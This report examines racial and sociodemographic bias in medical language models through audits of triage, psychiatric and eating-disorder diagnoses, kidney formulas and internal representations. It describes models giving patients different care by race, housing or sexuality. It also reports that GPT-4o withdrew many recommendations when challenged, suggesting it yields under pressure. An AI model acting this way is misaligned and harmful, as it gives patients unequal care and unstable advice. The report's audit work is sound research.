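| Formula | Median error, Black people | Median error, others | Within 30% of the true value, Black people | Within 30% of the true value, others |
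|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine and race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Removing race from the formula more than doubled the gap between the groups' median errors, from 3.2 to 7.6, but nearly closed the gap in how many people got a roughly correct estimate. Which formula is fairer depends on which gap matters more and on how doctors use the estimate. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, and one that is too low can lead a doctor to give too little of a drug that the kidneys clear. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations favour race-free estimates for decisions about medicines too, and in June they were still calling for a nationwide switch.

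The old adjustment reflected a real pattern in the data, in which Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same kidney function. Muscle was the usual explanation, but *Time for some new Equations*, from NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists, describes research in which measures of body composition did not explain the pattern. That research also found that a different blood marker, cystatin C, makes the race adjustment unnecessary. NIDDK advises measuring both markers when possible, especially when a result is close to a cut-off. For the man with an eGFR of 19.1, a good model would use the 2021 formula and suggest a cystatin C test, whatever his race.

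### When an answer should change with race

There isn't always a better test to order, and some diseases really are more common in some groups. Group averages matter most when a doctor knows little else about the patient. Suppose that, among patients with a certain cough, 3% of one group and 1% of another have a particular lung disease. An X-ray then shows something 20 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The probability of disease rises to 38% for a patient from the first group and 17% for one from the second, and both need further tests. If the finding were 1,000 times as common, as it might be with a good biopsy, the probabilities would be 97% and 91%.

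A model can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. If Black people are 13% of the population and three times as likely as everyone else to have sarcoidosis, about 31% of patients with the disease are Black. In GPT-4's practice cases, 97% of sarcoidosis patients were Black, which would be accurate only if Black people were more than 200 times as likely as everyone else to have it.

One argument for ignoring race is that it is a crude substitute for something a doctor could ask about or measure. For the teenager with a sore throat, sexual history and a throat swab are far better evidence about gonorrhoea than race is. Adjusting for race can also make the effects of bad conditions look normal. If polluted air has damaged many Black patients' lungs, a formula that sets their normal lung function 10–15% lower will classify some of that damage as healthy. *Clinical Algorithms and the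 Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports estimates that the race-neutral lung equations help doctors recognise disease in Black patients earlier. A growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

But ignoring race can make predictions worse for the people it is meant to protect. The same review cites warnings that removing a strong predictor could widen disparities. In the earlier example of incomplete family histories, a model that did not include race underestimated Black participants' risk.

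Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more generally that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when to do so. Some of the questions depend on facts, such as the US military draft applying only to men, and others on values or mere associations. They found that methods for reducing bias can backfire on such questions, much as Zack's instruction to avoid bias made GPT-4's practice patients less realistic. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Making them identify the differences before deciding improved results on four sets of questions.

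Separating facts from values helps with medical answers too. GPT-3.5 predicted lower costs for Black patients, which may have been realistic, as the 2019 care algorithm's predictions were. An accountant could reasonably use such a forecast, but a doctor could not reasonably use it to decide who needs care.

A race-dependent answer therefore seems justified only if the difference is real, the model gets its size about right, and using it helps the patient more than asking or testing directly would. Asking a young Black patient with unexplained anaemia about sickle cell disease, as in the earlier example, meets these conditions, but the sore throat diagnoses do not.

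Paired prompts can't make this distinction because they show only that the answer changed. Zack and colleagues partly avoided the problem by choosing cases in which race should not matter, though they concede that experts might still have listed different diagnoses for different groups. An audit could also include cases in which doctors have decided beforehand that the answer should change. Otherwise a model that ignored race would get a perfect score, even where ignoring it harms patients.

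## One thousand emergency cases, each in 32 versions

Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4's diagnoses on 19 cases, which is not enough to show how common race-dependent output is or whether other models share the problem. A team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system and medical school, used paired prompts on a much larger scale. Before journal review, the team released *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a preprint covering 500 emergency cases, nine models and 432,000 answers. The version published in Nature Medicine in April 2025 had 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

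### How to build a paired-prompt audit

Omar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 short vignettes, with ages and complaints in roughly the proportions that US emergency departments see. They left Claude out of the test in case it handled its own cases differently. Two physicians read 200 of the vignettes and revised fewer than 5% of those. Patients invented by a model may be tidier than real ones, but half of the cases in the published version came from real patients, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

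Next, the researchers make sure the text gives no hint of the patient's race, sexuality, income or housing, so that it can serve as a neutral control. If a vignette already mentioned that the patient had come from a shelter, adding the word "unhoused" (homeless) would give the model no new information, and the audit would miss the word's effect. The patient's age stays in because it matters medically.

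The researchers then copy the control and add one label to each copy. The preprint used 23 labels for race or ethnicity, gender identity, sexual orientation, income, work and housing. With one label at a time, it is clear which label changed the answer, but the audit can't show how a model treats a patient who is both Black and unhoused. Three versions of one of the preprint's cases look roughly like this:

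| Version | Text | Mental health assessment, according to most models |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 70-year-old patient, severe chest pain radiating to the back, known hypertension | Not indicated |
| Race label | 70-year-old Black patient, severe chest pain radiating to the back, known hypertension | Indicated |
| Housing label | 70-year-old unhoused patient, severe chest pain radiating to the back, known hypertension | Indicated |

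At least five of the nine models changed their answer in this way, and two physicians saw no reason for a mental health assessment.

The researchers fixed the options in advance so that a computer could compare the answers. Each model classed a case as "urgent" or "non-urgent" and a mental health assessment as "indicated" or "not indicated". It had four options for further tests, from none to advanced imaging, and four for treatment, from outpatient care to intensive care.

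The team ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families on their default settings. Each model answered four questions about 24 versions of each of 500 cases, for 432,000 answers in all. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, which uses the same method, explains that if two versions differ in one attribute and the model's answers differ, the attribute caused the difference. The test can't show why the model responded to that attribute. Omar and colleagues also asked each question only once, so any single changed answer might be random variation, but random changes mostly cancel out when averaged over 500 cases.

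The researchers compare the answers with the control to see whether a label changed them, and with doctors' judgments to see which were wrong. In the preprint, physicians checked only selected cases. The published version includes a wider comparison, and UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

Finally, the researchers have to allow for the number of comparisons. Twenty-three labels, four questions and nine models make 828. At the usual 5% threshold, about 41 of them would be statistically significant by chance even if no label had any effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common remedy, ranks the results by p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the label had no effect. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 828, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. The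 largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to about 5%. The preprint's methods don't include a correction of this kind.

### Race compared with housing, income and sexuality

These are the significant differences from the control in the preprint, with all nine models combined:

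| Decision | Race or ethnicity labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Higher for Black and Native American patients | Higher for unhoused and transgender patients |
| Further tests | No difference reported | More advanced for high-income patients, less for low-income patients |
| Level of care | Higher for Arab, Black and Middle Eastern patients | Higher for unhoused and transgender patients, lower for middle-income patients and students |
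| Mental health assessment | No increase reported | More often for unhoused, bisexual, gay or lesbian, and transgender patients |

The size of the effects varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, urgency rose by 0.015 to 0.018 for Black patients and the other groups in the first row. Because the model had only two options, this means it rated one or two more patients in every 100 as urgent. Recommendations for a mental health assessment rose by 0.025 to 0.322, depending on the group, or up to 32 more patients in every 100. The preprint's discussion gives the increase as 41% for unhoused patients and about 32% for LGBTQIA+ patients (gay, bisexual, transgender and related identities), but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points.

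In the preprint, the large effects came from housing, sexuality and gender identity. The effects of race on urgency and admission were small and statistically weak, with reported p-values of 0.02 and 0.043. The table lists 20 significant results (counting transgender men and women separately) out of 92 comparisons, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would require a p-value below about 0.011, which neither race result meets. Compared with the preprint, UCSF's summary is therefore misleading about race when it says that the labels Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ all made the models much more likely to recommend urgent treatment, an invasive procedure or a mental health assessment.

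The published version seems to have dealt with this weakness. It had twice as many cases, and its main findings survived a correction for multiple comparisons, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026). Surviving the correction makes chance a less likely explanation for an effect, but it doesn't mean the effect is large. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated.

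The combined results also hide how much the nine models differed. Only two showed significant differences in urgency. One was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated Black and Native American patients as urgent 5 percentage points more often than the control. Omar and colleagues also gave each model a bias score for each question, which was the average size of the gap between the labelled groups and the control. For mental health assessments, the scores ranged from 2.2% for the smaller Gemma model to 25.0% for the larger Qwen model. No model scored above 2.4% on any other question. Because the score ignores the direction of each gap, random variation would give even an unbiased model a score above zero, so scores of 1% or 2% are weak evidence of bias.

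The preprint concludes that neither a model's size nor whether it is open or proprietary affects its bias. The scores show no consistent pattern by size. The larger Gemma model did worse than the smaller one on mental health (11.4% against 2.2%), while the larger Llama model did slightly better (6.5% against 8.7%). But the study included only one proprietary model, which is only weak evidence about proprietary models in general.

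The neutral control can also mislead. The preprint describes five cases in which most models began to recommend a mental health assessment when the researchers added certain labels, and "heterosexual" was one of those labels in four of them. Doctors don't usually mention a patient's sexual orientation in a note about a back strained by lifting a box, so a model may treat any mention of it as relevant. This can't fully explain the results, because across all the cases the models recommended assessments more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones. But the possible effect of mentioning a label at all is a good reason to compare patients labelled Black with patients labelled White, as well as with patients who have no label.

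The team also questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment for a labelled patient but not for the control. In 30 cases it explicitly cited the patient's identity or circumstances, often arguing that such patients are vulnerable and that doctors overlook their needs. When challenged, it withdrew 20 of these 30 recommendations and 4 of the other 10. UCSF reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, which matches the 20 out of 30, but the share across all 40 cases is 60%. The preprint describes no similar challenge to GPT-4o's answers about control patients, so some of the reversals may only show that it tends to change its answers when challenged.

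### When more care does harm

A recommendation for extra care can still be biased against a patient. For example, severe chest pain that spreads to the back, in someone with high blood pressure, can mean a tear in the body's main artery, which needs a scan at once. A recommendation for a mental health assessment could lead a busy doctor to think of anxiety instead. Omar and colleagues warn that such recommendations can lead doctors to label a physical illness as psychological, and can add to stigma and mistrust.

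Unneeded tests and admissions carry risks too. CT scans use radiation and often find harmless abnormalities that lead to further procedures, and hospital patients can catch infections. Triage sets the order in which patients are seen, so when a model moves one patient up, someone else waits longer. If staff notice that the model exaggerates the urgency of unhoused patients, they may start to ignore it even when such a patient is in danger.

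Extra care can be appropriate, however. If a model generally underestimates urgency, a small rise in Black patients' ratings makes them more accurate. A mental health assessment might also help many unhoused patients, since depression is more common among them, according to the preprint. Determining whether the change helped or harmed patients requires a reference standard, so the published version's comparison with doctors matters more than its extra cases.

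### The same design in other settings

Levartovsky, a gastroenterologist, worked with members of the same team on *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models on 100 cases of bowel complaints. Each case had 34 versions, some with combined labels such as "Black transgender woman". The clearest differences again concerned mental health. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the control, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients. These differences remained statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. If a model referred 20% of control patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean that it referred about 29% of Black unhoused patients. Unhoused patients of every race had higher odds, and the paper attributes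 the pattern to transgender identity and poverty, not to race alone.

In dizziness cases, the effect went the other way. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 cases, each in 34 versions, with five questions per version and ten repeats of every prompt, for 2.04 million answers. When the diagnosis was uncertain, the models recommended mental health referral less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points), Black unhoused patients (9.1 points) and unhoused patients (7.7 points). They also recommended brain imaging 4 points more often for low-income patients, whereas the 2024 preprint had found less testing for them. Different models, cases or question wording could each explain the reversals. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's bias in one clinic will run in the same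 direction in another. The gaps shrank when cases included clearer diagnostic information, which fits the earlier finding that race changed GPT-4's answers mainly when several diagnoses were plausible.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, but followed Zack's design instead, with the same 19 diagnostic cases. Every patient had a sex, an ethnicity (Han Chinese or minority), an education, an income and an insurance status. Two values for each make 32 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 25 times. This design shows the effect of ethnicity averaged over patients of every sex, education, income and insurance status. It could also reveal traits that have a larger effect in combination than they do separately.

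Changing the patient's ethnicity significantly shifted the rank of the experts' preferred diagnosis in 7 of the 19 cases, with no group consistently worse off. The models recommended referral to another facility 1.1 percentage points more often for minority patients than for Han patients, and 4.5 points more often for uninsured patients than for insured ones. Liu and colleagues interpret the extra referrals as hospitals turning away patients who may not pay, a real problem in China, although a referral can also send a patient to a better hospital. They found no significant difference in advanced imaging. The largest gap they report was between education levels. In one case of anxiety, Qwen put the right diagnosis among its top three for 98.3% of patients with little education and 30.8% of those with a university education.

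### What the 2025 review counted

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review, which gathers every study that meets set criteria so that no single result dominates. It covers 24 studies published up to July 2024 and reports that 22 found bias. Of the 11 studies that examined race or ethnicity, 10 found racial or ethnic bias.

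That count is too high. The review's table of results lists three of the eleven studies as finding no significant racial bias: the test of GPT-4 by Ito and colleagues, and the studies by Hanna and by Andreadis. By that table, at most 8 of the 11 found racial bias. Two of the eleven, one on advice to students and one on pictures of surgeons, provide little evidence about how a model treats patients. The review acknowledges that studies without positive findings are less likely to be published, so even a correct count would probably exaggerate how common bias is.

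### Large samples, forced choices and stated labels

With enough answers, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose models rate 85% of control patients and 86.5% of Black patients as urgent. With 500 answers for each group, chance could easily explain the gap. With 4,500, the number per label in the preprint when all nine models are combined, the gap just reaches significance. With 9,000, the same gap is clearly significant.

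One way to handle this is to set a threshold below which a difference is too small to matter. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* did so for 5.3 million ratings of whether patients were eligible for medical trials. On a scale from 1 to 5, it treated differences under 0.10 as trivial. White men scored 0.036 higher than the control, and although the confidence interval excluded zero, the difference was well below the threshold. Only homelessness exceeded it, lowering eligibility by 0.121. The models also rated unhoused patients 0.595 points lower for how well they would stick to the treatment. These three results would have looked much the same in an audit that reported only p-values.

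Fixed answer options create a different problem. A yes-or-no question about mental health makes the model address something it might never have raised about a patient with back pain. The preprint's figures show how models answer that question, but a patient who described the pain to a chatbot might get no advice about mental health. The options can also hide bias, because the model can rate two patients "urgent" but give one a much less helpful explanation.

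The nine models in the original study are now old, but newer ones haven't all done better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for 100% of patients with some LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41–73% for GPT-4o. A rate of 100% is hard to defend, but the comparison may be unfair. In the 2024 preprint, 40.6% and 73.3% are GPT-4o's increases over the control for transgender men and unhoused patients, not the share of patients it referred.

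The same test gave a more reassuring result for OpenEvidence, a chatbot many US doctors use. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied it to 100 emergency cases with 20 labels. OpenEvidence was consistent across labels on triage, tests and treatment, but its answers on mental health screening varied sharply. These results suggest that mental health questions should be audited separately, even for a tool that is consistent elsewhere.

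All these studies state the patient's identity outright, and bias triggered that way may be the easiest for developers to find and train away. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) or fibromyalgia (a chronic pain condition). The study varied each patient's name, age, gender and race, except that all the sickle cell patients were Black. It also varied how the doctor wrote about the patient. The doctor might write that a man "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version, and that he "is insisting" his pain is 10/10 in the stigmatising one. The test results and vital signs stayed the same.

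Doubtful, blaming or insulting language changed the models' treatment choices far more than the patient's demographic details. One such sentence shifted the choices towards less intensive care, and more sentences shifted them further. The small effect of race is encouraging but not conclusive, because Huang and colleagues set the models to always pick the most likely token. That setting can hide a real change in the probabilities, as in the example of the woman with chest tightness at the start of this report.

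If doctors write more sceptically about Black patients, a model can treat those patients worse even though swapping "Black" for "White" in a note doesn't change its answer. The researchers tried two remedies on the worst-affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason for longer before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

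## Psychiatric cases with race stated, implied or hidden

Psychiatrists diagnose depression and schizophrenia from what patients say, how they behave and what other people report, because no blood test or scan can confirm either condition. This leaves room for a doctor's assumptions. Black Americans are about 2.4 times as likely as White Americans to receive a schizophrenia diagnosis, according to Lutton's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* (2025). Doctors may be missing depression in some of these patients. In one clinic's records, cited in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, African American patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis were more likely than White patients to screen positive for moderately severe or severe depression.

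Models learn partly from text about psychiatric diagnoses, so several teams have tested them on psychiatric cases. Some tests state the patient's race and others only hint at it, and this choice affects the results.

### Ten cases in three versions

Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025) tested whether models diagnose and treat Black psychiatric patients differently. They used ten invented cases, two each for schizophrenia, depression, anxiety, ADHD and eating disorders. According to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*, each case had three versions. The neutral version didn't mention race, the implicit version gave the patient a name that research links with Black Americans, and the explicit version kept that name and stated that the patient was Black. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a locally trained model, NewMes-15, each gave a diagnosis and a treatment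 plan for every version, for a total of 120 answers.

A clinical neuropsychologist and a social psychologist scored the answers for bias from 0 to 3, with 3 the worst. Most diagnoses scored 1.5 or below, Lutton reports. Treatment plans did worse, and most of the models scored 2.0 or above on treatment for schizophrenia and anxiety. NewMes-15 had the highest scores overall and Gemini the lowest. These are the clearest examples that TechTarget gives:

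| Model | Case | What changed when the case stated that the patient was Black |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Anxiety | It put more emphasis on drinking less alcohol |
| ChatGPT and NewMes-15 | ADHD | They left out medication |
| Claude | Depression | It suggested guardianship |

Under guardianship, a court gives someone else the power to make the patient's decisions, so suggesting it for one patient but not for another with the same symptoms is a serious difference.

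But the researchers took only one answer from each model for each version, as the psychiatrist Gershengoren (2025) points out in *Generative AI*. Suppose a model suggests guardianship in one of every five answers to a case, whatever the patient's race. It would do so in the explicit version and neither of the others about 13% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8). With 40 combinations of model and case, about five would show that pattern by chance. A treatment plan also contains many recommendations, and any of them could appear in some versions and not others by chance.

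None of the three versions described a White patient, so the study can't separate the effect of a Black patient's name from the effect of adding any name. Gershengoren adds that the neutral cases may have contained hints of race. The raters agreed closely, which suggests they shared a standard, though other psychiatrists might not accept it.

The finding that schizophrenia showed the most bias is based on two cases. Ten cases are enough to suggest which faults to look for, such as omitted medication and unnecessary guardianship, but too few to establish how common these faults are, which diagnoses are worst affected or which model is safest.

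### Why treatment changed more than diagnosis

The gap between diagnosis and treatment may come from how the cases are written. Case writers usually include enough symptoms to point to one diagnosis, which leaves little room for race to change a model's answer. They leave the treatment open, and several plans may be reasonable for the same patient.

The 2026 eating-disorder study supports this explanation. It tested ten models from five families on 1,152 short cases, each with a header that gave the patient's race, sex, age, income, English proficiency and whether they lived in a city. Half of the cases clearly described anorexia, and the rest were ambiguous, with symptoms such as weight loss, low appetite and social withdrawal. The models had to name a single diagnosis.

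For the clear cases, almost every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was. For the ambiguous ones, the answers differed greatly by race:

| Patients in ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62.0% |
| Latine (Hispanic) | 7.4% | 71.0% |

Asian patients received an anorexia diagnosis in 46.4% of ambiguous cases, more often than any other group. The diagnoses in the ten-case study may have been too obvious for race to matter, so its low diagnosis scores don't show that models diagnose psychiatric patients fairly.

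The paper overstates the gap when it describes Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to be diagnosed with depression, because six is the odds ratio. Based on the rates in the table, Black patients are 2.5 times as likely to receive the diagnosis, and Latine patients are 2.9 times as likely rather than nine.

Averaging men and women together also hides a strange pattern. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, so about half of White men must have received one. Black men had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White men, so the excess among Black patients came entirely from women. For the average for Black patients to reach 62%, the rate for Black women must have been above 74%. The researchers say that they kept the clinical text identical within each matched pair, but a jump from zero for White women to over 74% for Black women across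 ten models is still surprising. Someone should check the published cases for an error before relying on this result.

It is also unclear which patients got the worse answer. The researchers designed the ambiguous cases to suggest anorexia more than anything else. But in the example they print, the patient has a flat mood, denies being preoccupied with food or weight and has no unusual concerns about body image. Many doctors would think of depression first. If those doctors are right, the models did worse for the White patients. The study shows that the answers depended on race, but without a reference standard it can't show whom that harmed.

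### Extra diagnoses

A test that checks answers against a reference standard can still miss bias if the scoring is too generous. In *Implicit gender, racial, and ethnic biases in large language models*, Pendse, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 97 psychiatric training cases with known diagnoses. They changed names, pronouns and descriptions to create versions for 39 demographic groups, then studied the most accurate model, GPT-4o, in more detail.

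GPT-4o named at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, with no significant difference by race. It was more accurate for women and less accurate for non-binary patients. But in 70.3% of cases it also added diagnoses the patient didn't have, and these differed by race. Only patients of colour received diagnoses of antisocial behaviour or cultural bereavement, which is grief over losing one's home culture. GPT-4o also used words like "disruptive" more often for Black men.

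An accuracy score based only on whether the answer includes the right diagnosis would not reflect any of this. The extra material can do harm, since a note that mentions antisocial behaviour may make the next doctor wary of the patient.

A diagnosis given only to patients of colour is stronger evidence of bias the more often it appeared. Suppose four-fifths of the versions describe patients of colour, and GPT-4o gives a diagnosis three times at random. The chance that all three go to patients of colour is about 50%. If it gives the diagnosis 20 times, the chance that all 20 do is only about 1%.

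### Names, dialect and writing style

Models may handle race best when it is stated explicitly, because developers train them to avoid stereotypes and the training examples are likely to mention race openly. A model could learn to avoid stereotypes when it reads the word "Black" but still apply them when a name or way of speaking implies that the patient is Black. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, give this as a reason for using names in their audit, and they cite research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models made covertly racist decisions about people based on dialect alone. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) also found hidden associations in models that seem unbiased when asked directly. In one test of eight models, where a score of 0.5 meant no bias, the average was 0.63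 for a category about weapons and 0.47, which showed no clear bias, for one about guilt.

Two labels for the same group can have different associations. In 2020, *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* measured which psychiatric terms were closest to various group names in an older type of language software. The closest term to "African American" was schizoaffective disorder, and the closest to "Black" was bipolar disorder. Both links were weak, with similarity scores of 0.18 and 0.13, but an audit that used only one label would have reported a different stereotype depending on the label.

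Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this problem on current models with 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. In the health prompts, users described symptoms and asked whether they should seek care. The correct answer never depended on race. The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways:

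| Cue | Example for a Black user |
|---|---|
| Explicit label | A memory note says that the user is a Black male |
| Name | A memory note gives the user's name as Tyrone |
| Dialect | The user writes, "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" |
| Earlier conversation | The prompt begins with a chat by a Black user about converting a Cadillac to electric power |

The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each prompt, they measured how much adding a cue changed the answer. They then correlated these changes across prompts to check whether two cues affected the same prompts' answers in the same way. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

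| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, name and explicit label | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialect and any other cue | 0.49 |
| Same race, different types of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. A memory note with a White person's name changed the answers in much the same way as a note with a Black person's name. The ten-case study had no White version, which is a serious gap because some of the changes that Bouguettaya's team attributed to a Black patient's name might have appeared with any name.

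A high correlation doesn't rule out bias. If a model advised every Black user to see a doctor five percentage points less often than a White user with the same symptoms, the correlation would still be perfect. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average answers for Black and White users. Explicit labels and dialect often produced a difference, while names and earlier conversations produced little or none. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some cues and White users with others.

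These results don't fit the theory that models avoid bias when race is stated but show it when race is hidden. Names produced smaller gaps than explicit labels, and the guardianship suggestion in the ten-case study appeared only when the case stated the patient's race, not when it gave the name alone. The theory fits the dialect results better, but dialect changes the grammar of the whole message, and a model may be reacting to the unfamiliar grammar rather than to race. Either way, a Black patient who writes in that dialect gets a different answer. The cause matters to developers because training a model to ignore race won't help if it is misreading the grammar.

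### Typos, extra spaces and dramatic language

*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) points out that most psychiatric audits use cases written in a clinician's style. Patients who ask a chatbot for help write differently from clinicians and from one another. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those differences matter, using more than 200 health questions from Reddit users and simulated cancer patients.

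The researchers altered each question in nine ways that left the medical facts intact. Two of the changes swapped or removed the patient's gender. The others made the language more uncertain or more colourful, added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in all capitals or all lower case. The typos and spaces imitated the writing of patients with limited English or little experience of technology. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered each version at least three times. They recorded whether the models advised patients to manage the problem themselves, come in for a visit or get further medical resources such as tests.

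Colourful language had the largest effect, with a shift rate of 12.9% for advice on self-management. The rate was 9.8% for uncertain language, 7.0% for typos and 6.4% for extra spaces. Many of the shifts were towards less care, and some of these were mistakes when compared with clinicians' answers. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. MIT News reports that changes like these led models to wrongly advise more women than men against seeking medical care.

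Blank spaces might affect women more than men because messy text makes the model less certain of its answer, so that other details, including gender, can tip the decision. That would resemble the eating-disorder results, in which race mattered only in ambiguous cases.

The study didn't measure differences by race, so it can't show that these errors affect Black or Hispanic patients more. They would if those patients were more likely to write in ways that lead a model to make errors, as patients with limited English might be. The study also tested this only indirectly, because software made all the changes. One of the tested Llama models made the tone changes and may have altered more than the tone. Messages from real patients who are still learning English would be better evidence.

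### Why deleting the race field isn't enough

Hospitals can remove the race field and the patient's name from a record so that a model can't react to either, but weaker cues can together still suggest the patient's race. Suppose 13% of a hospital's patients are Black, and a record contains three details, such as a postcode, a type of insurance and a turn of phrase, each three times as common among Black patients as among others. If the details are independent, together they raise the probability that the patient is Black from 13% to 80%. Real details overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a long record contains far more than three. Outside medicine, Young and Matthews cite a study in which nine open models could pick up people's identity from résumés with the identifying details removed.

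Some cues to a patient's race can't be deleted without harming the patient. A doctor needs to know about sickle cell disease, although in the United States it strongly suggests that the patient is Black. A psychiatric note needs to describe the patient's behaviour, but that description may depend on the patient's race. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* examined notes from an emergency department and found that the share of negative sentences was the strongest predictor of a schizophrenia diagnosis, even after accounting for race, sex and known risk factors. That share was higher for Black patients. Doctors may write more negatively about people who are more severely ill, so the link doesn't prove that the wording led to the diagnosis. But leaving the race field blank doesn't remove that wording from the notes given to a model.

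A model can also treat patients differently without working out their race. It can react directly to a dialect or a negative sentence, much as the 2019 care algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without receiving their race. To check whether a deletion worked, a hospital would have to compare the model's errors for Black and White patients afterwards, so its auditors need the race field even if the model doesn't use it.

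### Looking for race inside a model

Researchers can also look for race in the model's internal calculations. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined these numbers while models wrote short patient cases, and found that some of the information about a patient's race or sex was concentrated in particular places.

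They then used a method called patching, in which a researcher runs the model on a text about, say, a Black patient and saves the numbers from one of those places. The researcher then runs the model on a text that doesn't mention race, replaces the numbers in the same place with the saved ones and lets the model finish. If the answer changes, the replaced numbers caused the change, since the prompt stayed the same. This avoids the problem with dialect, where the grammar changes along with the cue.

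Ahsan and colleagues applied patching to a question about patients' risk of depression. The model OLMo gave different answers depending on the race or sex they inserted. They report that the differences followed a similar trend when race or sex was stated explicitly, but caution that the two kinds of bias may not always match. They chose depression because doctors diagnose it more often in women and in Black adults, so the model may have learned these diagnosis rates, whether or not they reflect real differences in illness.

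This is good evidence that the model's internal representation of race can change a medical answer. But erasing that representation might not make the answers fair, because the model might store race in several places, and the negative sentences and missing diagnoses would still be in the record. Erasing the representation could also make the model overlook race where it is medically useful. Outsiders would find the same experiment harder to run on a commercial chatbot, because they need access to the numbers inside the model.

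Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, instead examined the probabilities that ClinicalBERT gives to individual words. ClinicalBERT is an older and much smaller language model that fills in missing words in medical notes. It was trained on general text and then on hospital notes. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male" into 98 sentences from those notes and measured the probability of words such as "agreed", "requested" and "declined".

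ClinicalBERT gave all three words a lower probability for Black patients than for White men, as if Black patients took less part in decisions about their care. The model does not seem to have learned this from the hospital notes, where "requesting" appeared 8.5 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.5 times for White patients, and "refused" appeared 15.4 and 7.8 times. Of 32 significant differences in the model, 21 ran opposite to the differences in the notes, which Soetan takes as direct evidence that the bias arose mostly within the model.

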